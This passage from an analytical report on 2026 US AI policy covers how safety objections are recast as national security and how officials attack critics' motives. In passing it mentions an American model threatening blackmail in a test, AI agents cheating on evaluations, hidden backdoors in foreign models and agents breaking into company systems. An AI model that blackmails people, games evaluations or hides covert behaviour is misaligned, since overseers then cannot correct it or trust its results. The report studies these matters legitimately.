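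Cruz's own bill is the best evidence on whether a safety objection could still change the outcome. Sources had told Gold in early September that it was the only viable option before 2027. On the morning of Warner's request, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Cruz, who had blocked one bill, was thus also a necessary partner on the other. Schatz wanted Congress to take up the issue after the election, or to return early if a catastrophe happened first.

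Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections (Smith and colleagues, Lawfare), so from January 2027 their chairs will choose the hearing titles and most of the witnesses. In the Senate, they will still need 60 votes to end debate on most bills, and any one senator can still refuse unanimous consent.

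## Safety concerns restated as national security in agency guidance

While Congress argued over a safety bill, federal agencies continued to test AI models. An agency's mandate, the official list of its duties, largely determines which dangers it tests for, and the Trump administration has rewritten the mandates that matter most for AI. The new mandates emphasize cyberattacks, weapons and Chinese models, but not discrimination or climate change. A researcher who wants an agency's help therefore has good reason to restate safety concerns as threats to national security.

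Suppose a researcher suspects that a model can behave well in tests and differently afterwards. The researcher could describe this as a risk for every developer, since training might produce such a model by accident, and recommend checking each model before release. Or the researcher could describe it as a threat, warning that China could hide such behaviour in a model that Americans download. Testers would run much the same experiments in either case, but the second description names an enemy, and officials can act on it without seeming to hold American companies back.

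When agency guidance restates a safety concern as a national security threat, it leaves out the American developer as a possible source of harm. It also leaves out accidents, because a threat implies intent. The remedy changes from delaying an American release to blocking a foreign one. If the agency classifies its results, the public never learns whether the researcher who raised the concern was right.

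These losses are avoidable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a government that fears a biological attack on its own territory and makes developers limit their models' biological capabilities, which would also protect other countries. Similarly, a rule that made companies guard their models against Chinese spies would also keep the models from terrorists. But a government that mainly wants to beat a rival is likely to militarize AI and take less care. In an extreme case, the rival might bomb its data centres to stop it from gaining an unbeatable lead. The effect on safety therefore depends on which danger officials have in mind and what they do about it.

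### A study of threats and risks in 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for threat-based and risk-based language in 25 texts from American government bodies, technical and scientific groups, CNN, and The New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 codes for themes such as "risk" or "adversary". Some codes came from securitization theory, and the researchers added others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

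"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575) and "regulation" (457). "Threat" had 383 uses and "adversary" 255. The combinations are more informative:

| Code | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" | Together with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
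| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

"Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, so a code equally associated with both should appear with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat". For "regulation" the ratio was more than nine to one, and for "militarization" it was only two and a half to one. "Militarization" also appeared with "adversary" 18 times, compared with once for "regulation". Writers of these texts tended to discuss regulation alongside risks and militarization alongside adversaries.

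The language differed between government bodies. In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.3 percent of all the codes applied and "militarization" 1.6 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, "regulation" was 3.3 percent and "militarization" 10.7 percent, and the commissioners mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" reached 43.7 percent in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so defence bodies describe enemies while civilian offices describe risks they can manage. They also considered whether the party in power explained the difference, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term. But they had too few texts to tell, and an order that Trump signed in December 2020 leaned toward the language of risk.

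The scientific groups mostly described a danger to humanity. No American agency has the job of protecting humanity, which helps explain why scientists who want an agency to act describe the danger as a threat to the nation.

The study examined speakers and not their audiences, so its code counts cannot show whether any of this language persuaded anyone. The comparison between government bodies also rests on a few documents of different kinds. The Congressional Research Service report was about AI and national security, so it had to discuss the armed forces whatever its writers thought about risk. The researchers chose government texts that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the totals don't measure how common such language is in government generally. A code like "control" could also cover both keeping an AI system in check and restricting chip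 exports. The study shows that vocabulary differs between documents, but finding out whether the treatment of objections also differs requires looking at what agencies must do.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that others had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The department then gave national security as the main reason for CAISI's own tests, so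 he evidently objected to it as a reason for rules but not for research.

CAISI's mandate is to evaluate AI capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess how capable American and foreign systems are, and look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The words "such as" allow it to test for other dangers. But American developers take part only through voluntary agreements, and CAISI cannot stop a release. The department did not mention discrimination, children, jobs or loss of control.

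Focusing on "demonstrable" risks could be a sensible way to set priorities, since a small staff should probably start with harms it can measure. But it could also exclude a danger that nobody has looked for yet. For example, the mandate directs the search for covert behaviour at foreign systems, but an American model threatened blackmail in the test Jack Clark described to Congress.

The centre has done more than its mandate requires. Its published work, as listed by NIST, includes assessments of several Chinese models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM. It also includes a guide to preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Both concern problems that can arise without any foreign enemy. The centre is also taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the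 extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

Research agreements give the government another way to choose which objections to examine. In February 2025 the institute signed one with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, and their first product came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions, called DualChem, whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions accurately, with the best reaching around 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

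Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry and that the company could build similar tests in any field officials cared about. Scale would profit from that work. Still, framing the tests around weapons produced evidence about how well companies' safeguards work, which a safety researcher with no interest in geopolitics would also want.

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Agencies therefore had to adopt the term before it was legally defined.

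The new name is pure national-greatness framing, because it makes the technology sound grander without identifying a threat. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump has described people who avoid the term as "the enemy", though he also said that AI might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. But the new name did not change what the centre must test. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

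Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute has continued to work with CAISI. Britain's Labour government was not claiming that the country would dominate the world in AI. So a government can move from "safety" to "security" without American-style talk of national greatness, although British ministers may have wanted to stay close to Washington.

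### Guidance on bias and federal use

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide for organizations that build or use AI. It covers much more than weapons. According to AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, the guide defines trustworthy AI as safe and secure but also transparent, protective of privacy, and fair "with managed harmful bias". In its Action Plan, the White House wanted NIST to delete references to diversity and climate change from the guide. A notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says a revised version is in progress.

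Organizations can still use the 2023 text until NIST finishes its revision. It is unclear how much NIST will cut. It could delete every mention of diversity and still keep the advice on checking whether a hiring system wrongly rejects qualified women. The discussion of data centre emissions would be harder to keep, because the guide has less reason to include it without the references to climate change.

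OMB, the president's budget office, sets rules for the government's own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in civilian agencies, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and offer people a way to appeal. Officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum dropped the Biden administration's explicit instructions on algorithmic discrimination, but an effect on civil rights can still make a use high-impact.

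None of these duties depends on China or a weapon. Someone who fears that a faulty program will deny disabled people their benefits can ask an agency for its tests without mentioning national security. This is an important exception to the general pattern, but it covers only the government's own use of AI, and OMB does not require a bank or an AI company to run the same checks.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order meant to keep ideological bias out of government AI, one of three covered in HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. OMB followed it in December with memorandum M-26-04, which requires agencies buying large language models to write the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts. Vendors may therefore have to show that a product is neutral. Before selling it to the public, however, they don't have to show the government that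 it would refuse to help with a chemical weapon.

### The national security directive of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, directs the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires that the systems they adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

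Controllability is defined as the ability to monitor a system and its results "and take corrective action as needed". Loss of control means people cannot reliably do this. So one of the most contested safety objections has become a requirement for military equipment. The directive makes agencies prioritize research on controllability if Congress provides the money, and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence director 120 days to submit standard testing methods.

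The directive requires agencies to test systems for reliability, availability and the protection of their data, among other things. Agencies must not develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Companies can choose whether to accept government help against theft, including distillation. If a supplier repeatedly acts against the directive's policies, for example by supplying uncontrollable systems, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

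Agencies could use the same penalty against a company that tries to limit what the government does with its AI. They must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is strong, since a soldier cannot rely on equipment that a supplier might switch off during a battle. But the clause puts a supplier's safety decision in the same category as enemy sabotage. A company that discovers its model picks the wrong targets in fog cannot simply withdraw it if the government disagrees or responds slowly.

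The directive replaced a memorandum Biden signed in 2024. The Benton Institute's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* lists the memorandum's aims as protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety in national security uses of AI. Trump's directive keeps civil liberties and privacy, and requires agencies to obey the Constitution and the law. It does not mention human rights, civil rights or discrimination, or use the word "safety". In a separate White House *Fact Sheet*, the administration said Biden's version had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

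Experts disagree about how much changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, wrote that the directive "pays lip service" to rights. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, were more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change", particularly in keeping human commanders responsible, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to follow its own text. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, read the directive as requiring both speed and safeguards.

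Nguyen also describes a change in who tests AI models. Under Biden, developers voluntarily submitted frontier models to NIST for testing. The directive has national security agencies build their own tests and write the required results into contracts. This makes the tests more binding, because contractors must pass them to get the money. But the rules cover only systems those agencies use, and the testing methods may be classified.

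Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on cyber defence, which led to a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework followed incidents in which AI agents broke into companies' systems. The order's stated policy is to protect systems from "external threats" and American inventions from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). Eastern Mirror reported that the order does not authorize "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) took the order and the directive together as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance". That description seems fair, since the administration had spent 2025 removing Biden's rules, but officials were cautious mainly about security.

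### Eleven objections compared

Trump still opposed slowing down. In September 2026 he backed industry self-regulation and promised to preserve the US lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The table compares that response with how officials have treated ten other objections. "Mixed" means officials accept part of an objection, or accept it only in some settings.

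| Objection | How officials restate it | Treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attackers could use AI against American networks | Tested, with companies' consent | Named in CAISI's mandate (U.S. Department of Commerce); voluntary hacking tests (Stanciuc) |
| Biological weapons | AI could help someone make a weapon | Tested, with companies' consent | Biosecurity is in the mandate (U.S. Department of Commerce); draft guidance covers uplift (NIST) |
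| Model theft | Adversaries steal American technology | Agencies must offer help; companies may refuse it | Partnerships against distillation (White House) |
| Chinese models | Foreign systems may hide backdoors or spread influence | Tested, with published assessments | Assessments of DeepSeek and Z.ai models (NIST) |
| Child safety | A matter for families and Congress, not security | Mixed: a legislative priority, but not in CAISI's mandate | March 2026 framework for Congress (White House); list of duties (NIST) |
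| Political bias | A threat to free speech | Prohibited in national security AI | Rule against ideological bias (White House) |
| Discrimination | No security version; officials associate it with ideology | Mixed: still in the 2023 guide, which NIST is revising | Fairness in the guide (AGORA); planned deletions (NIST) |
| Jobs | Workers need to be ready for AI | Mixed: training, but no test of job losses in CAISI's mandate | "AI-ready workforce" (White House); list of duties (NIST) |
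| Environmental cost | No security version | Being removed from NIST's guide | Planned deletion of climate change (NIST) |
| Loss of control | Military systems must obey their commanders | Mixed: required for national security AI, voluntary elsewhere | Controllability rule (White House); incident guide (NIST) |
| Calls to slow down | Delay would cost the country its lead | Refused as a legal duty | No compulsory approval (Eastern Mirror); support for self-regulation (IANS) |

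Safety objections that involve a weapon or a foreign adversary fared best in agency guidance, as we would expect if restating a concern as national security helps it gain acceptance. But officials might have chosen some of them for other reasons. A pathogen could kill millions of people, and testers can measure whether a model helps someone make one. An agency with a small staff could sensibly start with that risk even without AI competition from China.

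The administration made political neutrality a condition of government contracts while telling NIST to delete references to diversity. Partisan conflict explains this different treatment of political bias and discrimination better than national security does, since neither problem involves a weapon. Severity and ease of measurement don't explain it. A tester can look for either problem by giving a model pairs of questions that differ only in a person's race or only in a politician's party.

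Child safety also complicates the pattern, because its supporters never had to present it as a foreign threat. Both parties already cared about it, as the fight over the moratorium on state laws had shown.

Loss of control is the best example of what restating safety concerns as national security can achieve and what it leaves out. Officials who would not require a company to prove that its public chatbot is controllable do require that proof for a system soldiers will use, even though the technical problem may be almost identical. The differences are whom a failure would hurt and whether the government is responsible for the consequences.

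### Whether restatement protects safety or narrows it

Supporters of restating safety as security can point out that the AI Safety Institute survived. Its name made it an obvious target for an administration whose vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. The agreement with Scale began under the old name and produced a useful test under the newest one. If calling the work "security" lets staff keep checking whether models help people make weapons, insisting on "safety" could do a lot of harm for little gain. Nobody can know whether Trump would have closed the institute had it kept its name.

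Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name reflected a turn from long-term risks and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. The mandate partly supports this view, since CAISI must also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. That duty creates a conflict of interest if CAISI's own tests suggest that a foreign rule is justified.

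In a broader criticism, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and many safety advocates, including AI safety organizations, have used an alleged arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards for military AI. They call this "safety revisionism". In traditional engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings, and engineers judge it against a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but change their meaning, so a system can appear to have passed a demanding test when it has not.

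Khlaaf and Myers West take their model for setting a threshold from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target far below it. Experts would estimate the risks, but elected representatives and regulators would decide which ones the public should accept. Starr thought that autocracies and military organizations put the survival of the regime or the group first, whereas democracies also weigh harm to each individual. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that an argument about beating China moves American policy toward the autocratic way of weighing harm.

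Starr did this work during the nuclear arms race, when American engineers kept strict safety standards even as their government competed with the Soviet Union. Competition with a hostile power therefore does not by itself force a country to abandon thresholds. This supports the case for setting one for AI and weakens any claim that describing AI development as a race must lower standards.

NSPM-11 meets part of their demand. It defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, a definition aircraft engineers would recognize. But it sets no limit on how often a system may fail or how many civilians a failure may harm, and it doesn't specify who decides. Two agencies could both call a system reliable even if one accepts a failure in every thousand uses and the other accepts one in every million. The testing methods due under the directive could set those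 limits, but the public cannot debate the limits if they are secret.

Secrecy also affects the civilian tests. The White House finished its voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials have good reasons to hide some details, such as the exact questions in a test for weapons knowledge, because developers could train a model to pass and attackers could learn from the questions. They could still publish which dangers they test for, what results would worry them and how they would respond.

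Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they treat existential risk mainly as a pretext for faster military adoption. Some people argue that the danger is so great that America must build AI first. Others, including the scientists who asked for a pause, draw the opposite conclusion, and they had long wanted governments to study the controllability that NSPM-11 requires. Whether restating safety concerns as national security helps them depends on whether the work also protects people outside the armed forces.

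A law could settle part of that question. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. A president would find it harder to close or redirect a centre created by statute, but Congress would also have to decide whether the centre's duties cover American companies' accidents.

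## Attacks on the motives and loyalty of people who raise safety objections

Officials can respond to a safety objection by investigating the feared harm, as an agency does when it tests a model for weapons knowledge, or they can talk about the critics instead. They can call a critic mistaken, self-interested or disloyal, but only "mistaken" answers the objection. That reply means that the harm is unlikely, small or not worth the burden of preventing, and evidence can show who is right.

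As with the companies that promote the race argument, a critic's self-interest is a reason to check their claim more closely, but it does not show that the claim is wrong. If a water filter salesman reports finding lead in a town's water, he stands to profit, but the town can have another laboratory test a sample.

A critic's loyalty has almost nothing to do with whether a safety objection is correct, since even an enemy agent could truthfully report that a bridge is about to fall. Accusations of disloyalty mainly affect other people, who have to consider how they will be seen if they raise concerns too. National-greatness framing makes these accusations easier, because if AI leadership is a patriotic duty, anyone who wants to slow down is neglecting it.

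### Trump's statements of 13 and 14 September 2026

On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that "won't happen" and that they "shouldn't be bringing it up".

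Trump gave no reasons for saying that the dangers won't materialize, and by saying that critics shouldn't bring them up, he went beyond calling the critics mistaken and denied that they had any business speaking. He did not say who the negative forces were. The people who had raised the dangers that week included the heads of three leading AI companies and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the industry. AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) reports that Coxon had accused both of his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "gambling with our lives".

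House Speaker Mike Johnson made the race argument the same day without attacking anyone. He thought that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security, and he also wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away".

Trump wrote six posts about AI on Monday, by AFP's count in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Raw Story's *'Traitors beware'* (2026) reproduces most of the morning post. Trump began it by writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said his administration had stopped AI people from doing bad things, citing "Dario (Anthropic!)", who he said was now pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He also said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy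 about it is China". He ended with "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!"

Trump used the word "traitors" but did not say whom he meant. AFP reported that he was describing opponents of the technology. *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself* (Walker, 2026) treats the warning as addressed to anyone who backed regulation. Both interpretations go beyond his words. In the passages that *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes, Trump accuses Amodei of false innocence, not treason. "Leakers" fits people who disclose secrets better than people who propose laws. Raw Story mentions reports that Trump's own aides had pressed him to announce AI rules in a prime-time address, and those reports may have angered him.

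Still, a few lines earlier he had described a conspiracy that pleases China, and most readers would connect it with the traitors. He had also just boasted of criminal power over the companies. Because he named nobody, any employee thinking of speaking up could wonder whether the warning applied to them.

Beijing also had worries about AI. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered the country's security and singled out American models for their hacking abilities, according to AFP. China might well be glad if American companies slowed down, but it would presumably also be glad if the US Air Force grounded a faulty fighter jet, and the air force would still be right to ground it.

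In a later post Trump wrote that an AI takeover was a hoax, and compared the fear of it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Stan (2026) notes in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump also claimed Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, without saying where. This claim at least bears on a premise of the race argument, but it needs a source, because Chinese regulators had already delayed some of their own companies' models.

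The posts combine several replies, and some of them are ordinary arguments.

| What Trump said | What it amounts to | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The dangers "won't happen" | The critics are mistaken | Evidence of what AI systems can do and have done |
| America leads China and must stay ahead | Slowing down costs too much | An estimate of how much a particular rule would shorten the lead |
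| The government already has power over the companies | New rules are unnecessary | The laws that let officials stop a dangerous model |
| AI's leaders want rules that would bankrupt them | Their motives are suspicious | Evidence of what they gain |
| Takeover is a "HOAX" | The critics are deceiving the public | Evidence that they do not believe their own warnings |
| Only China is happy | The critics are helping a rival | Evidence of Chinese involvement, or of harm to the lead |
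| "Traitors" should beware | Somebody is disloyal | Nothing, because he named no person and no act |

The charge of a hoax looks weak on the evidence available that week. Mitchell quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, saying that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Hubinger may be badly wrong about the number, but a hoax requires someone who knows the claim is false. It would also be odd for Coxon to give up his job to join a hoax.

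Trump also treated opposition to data centres and fear of losing control of AI as one complaint. Opponents of data centres mostly object to electricity bills, water use and lost farmland, and many have no view on whether machines will escape control. He later called the whole backlash a Democratic hoax. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, contrasts this claim with polling from the same week in which 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centres.

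Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* (2026) reports a clear example of national-greatness framing, a post in which Trump attributed the "outburst" against AI to America's lead over every other country. This explanation treats criticism as a by-product of winning, so more criticism would be a sign of more success, and no critic could give him a reason to change course.

A rival explanation is that Trump answers most criticism this way. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists other things he has called hoaxes, including the Epstein files and the affordability crisis, neither of which involves a race against China. Basu describes the posts as the "partisan grammar" of Trump's movement applied to AI, and thinks that Trump now regards the AI boom as his own and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him his place in history. If so, the accusations owe more to Trump himself than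 to the national-greatness framing. The framing did let him accuse safety critics of helping China, a charge that would have been harder to make against people who complain about grocery prices.

### Sacks on capture and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has argued with safety advocates more systematically than Trump has, and has sometimes answered their arguments instead of questioning their motives. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he disputed the predictions of people he calls doomers and argued that humans were still in control of the technology. In September 2026, according to Superville and Tang, he told AI company leaders that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it. That is a fair challenge to a chief executive who calls for a slowdown while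 setting the pace. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind the others, which is why the executives wanted everyone to slow down together. An agreement among competitors could also raise antitrust problems.

Sacks made his best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, after Jack Clark of Anthropic posted about AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening the government into writing rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

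That November Sacks widened the charge from one company to a movement. He wrote that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) describes as an alleged $1 billion plot. The donors he meant included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Both gave money through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful causes to fund. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules or moratoriums and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

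The funding is a legitimate subject, and voters may want to know that a few rich people pay for much of the advocacy. But Sacks's conclusion also requires evidence that Americans distrust AI because of these groups and not because they worry about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills, and a list of grants doesn't provide that evidence. The same reasoning would also discredit his own side. Meta paid for advertisements against AI regulation, but that doesn't mean every objection to AI rules is manufactured.

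Sacks then brought party politics and national interest into his attacks. In January 2026 he equated calls for more safety with a willful abandonment of the AI race, in the words of Fortune (2026). In March he wrote on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026), which reported it with approval. By September, according to Basu, he and his podcast co-hosts were suggesting that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and competition from open-source AI.

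He has business interests too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' business ties, notes that he co-founded Craft Ventures, whose investments include the AI coding start-up Replit and the defence contractor Anduril. An investor in start-ups has a reason to dislike regulation. By the standard he applies to Anthropic, this would be enough to dismiss him, but that would be just as unfair, because his argument should be judged separately from his interests.

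### When large companies gain from safety rules

Economists have taken the idea behind his argument seriously at least since 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. The simplest way for a large company to benefit from regulation is through a fixed cost. A reporting rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% from a start-up with $50 million, which might have to close.

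A company can also gain from a rule that requires what it already does, because only its rivals have to change, or it can seek a ban on a competing product. Philip Morris, for example, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes. Its rivals called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising would make it harder to challenge the leading brand. Their objection had merit, but the law also restricted a product that kills a large share of its users, so it may have protected both smokers and Philip Morris.

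California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, is the best test of how well Sacks's charge fits the company. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already follow. This partly supports Sacks, since a self-interested company would pick a rule that places almost no burden on it. But Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so the law would give it little advantage over its most important rivals.

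The law also does not apply to the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to AI News, so the small developer in the example above would pay nothing. Among the companies it covers, $10 million would be the largest share of revenue, 2 percent, for those just over the threshold. Amodei told KQED he liked that the law distinguished between large and small companies because "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

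OpenAI's conduct is further evidence against the claim that rules of this kind benefit large developers, since OpenAI would then have had reason to want them. Its head of global affairs wrote to California's governor in August 2025, urging him not to pass regulations that might push AI start-ups out of the state. The letter did not name SB 53, and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called it misleading. OpenAI may have expected stricter laws to follow, or wanted a federal standard. Clark also wanted a federal standard and presented SB 53 as a blueprint for the meantime, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from fifty sets of state rules.

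The earlier fight over SB 1047 is more ambiguous. Anthropic helped to obtain changes to the bill and then cautiously supported it, with Amodei writing that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). A critic could say the company was editing its own regulation. But Amodei later told KQED that he had objected to the bill's precise tests because they were too rigid and would become outdated. A company that wanted to burden its smaller competitors might have kept those tests, since rigid tests are expensive.

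Other evidence could still prove Sacks right. Internal messages might show executives choosing a rule because it would ruin a competitor, or privately dismissing dangers they described in public. Anthropic might lobby to lower the revenue threshold, or to restrict open-weight models that tests had found harmless. Start-ups might leave the market once the laws take effect. None of this has come to light, and his charge is weak for SB 53. It would be stronger against a law requiring every developer to have a licence, or against testing rules that only a company with its own laboratory could meet.

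One of Trump's own arguments undercuts the charge. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump found the request suspicious because the rules would ruin the companies, but Sacks found it suspicious because they would make Anthropic rich, and the same rule can't do both to Anthropic. If Trump is right about the effect, the executives most likely asked for regulation because they believe the danger is real, although they may also doubt that any rule would be so harsh.

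### Replies that had to prove loyalty first

Clark called the October attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), but he is a major Democratic donor, so his support was unlikely to change minds in the White House.

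Anthropic's formal answer came a week after the accusation, and much of it concerned patriotism. Amodei (2025) began *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* by strongly agreeing with JD Vance that the country should maximize helpful uses of AI. He wrote that managing AI's effects should be "a matter of policy over politics", and that Anthropic and the administration both wanted America to secure its lead, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also listed the company's partnerships with federal agencies.

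Sacks had accused Anthropic of lobbying for its own profit, and Amodei's list of government partnerships did not rebut that. Amodei seems to have judged that he needed to establish his loyalty before officials would listen to anything else. He also had a commercial reason to flatter them, since the government was a customer. Either way, he used space in the statement to describe the company's patriotism when he could have explained what the state laws were for.

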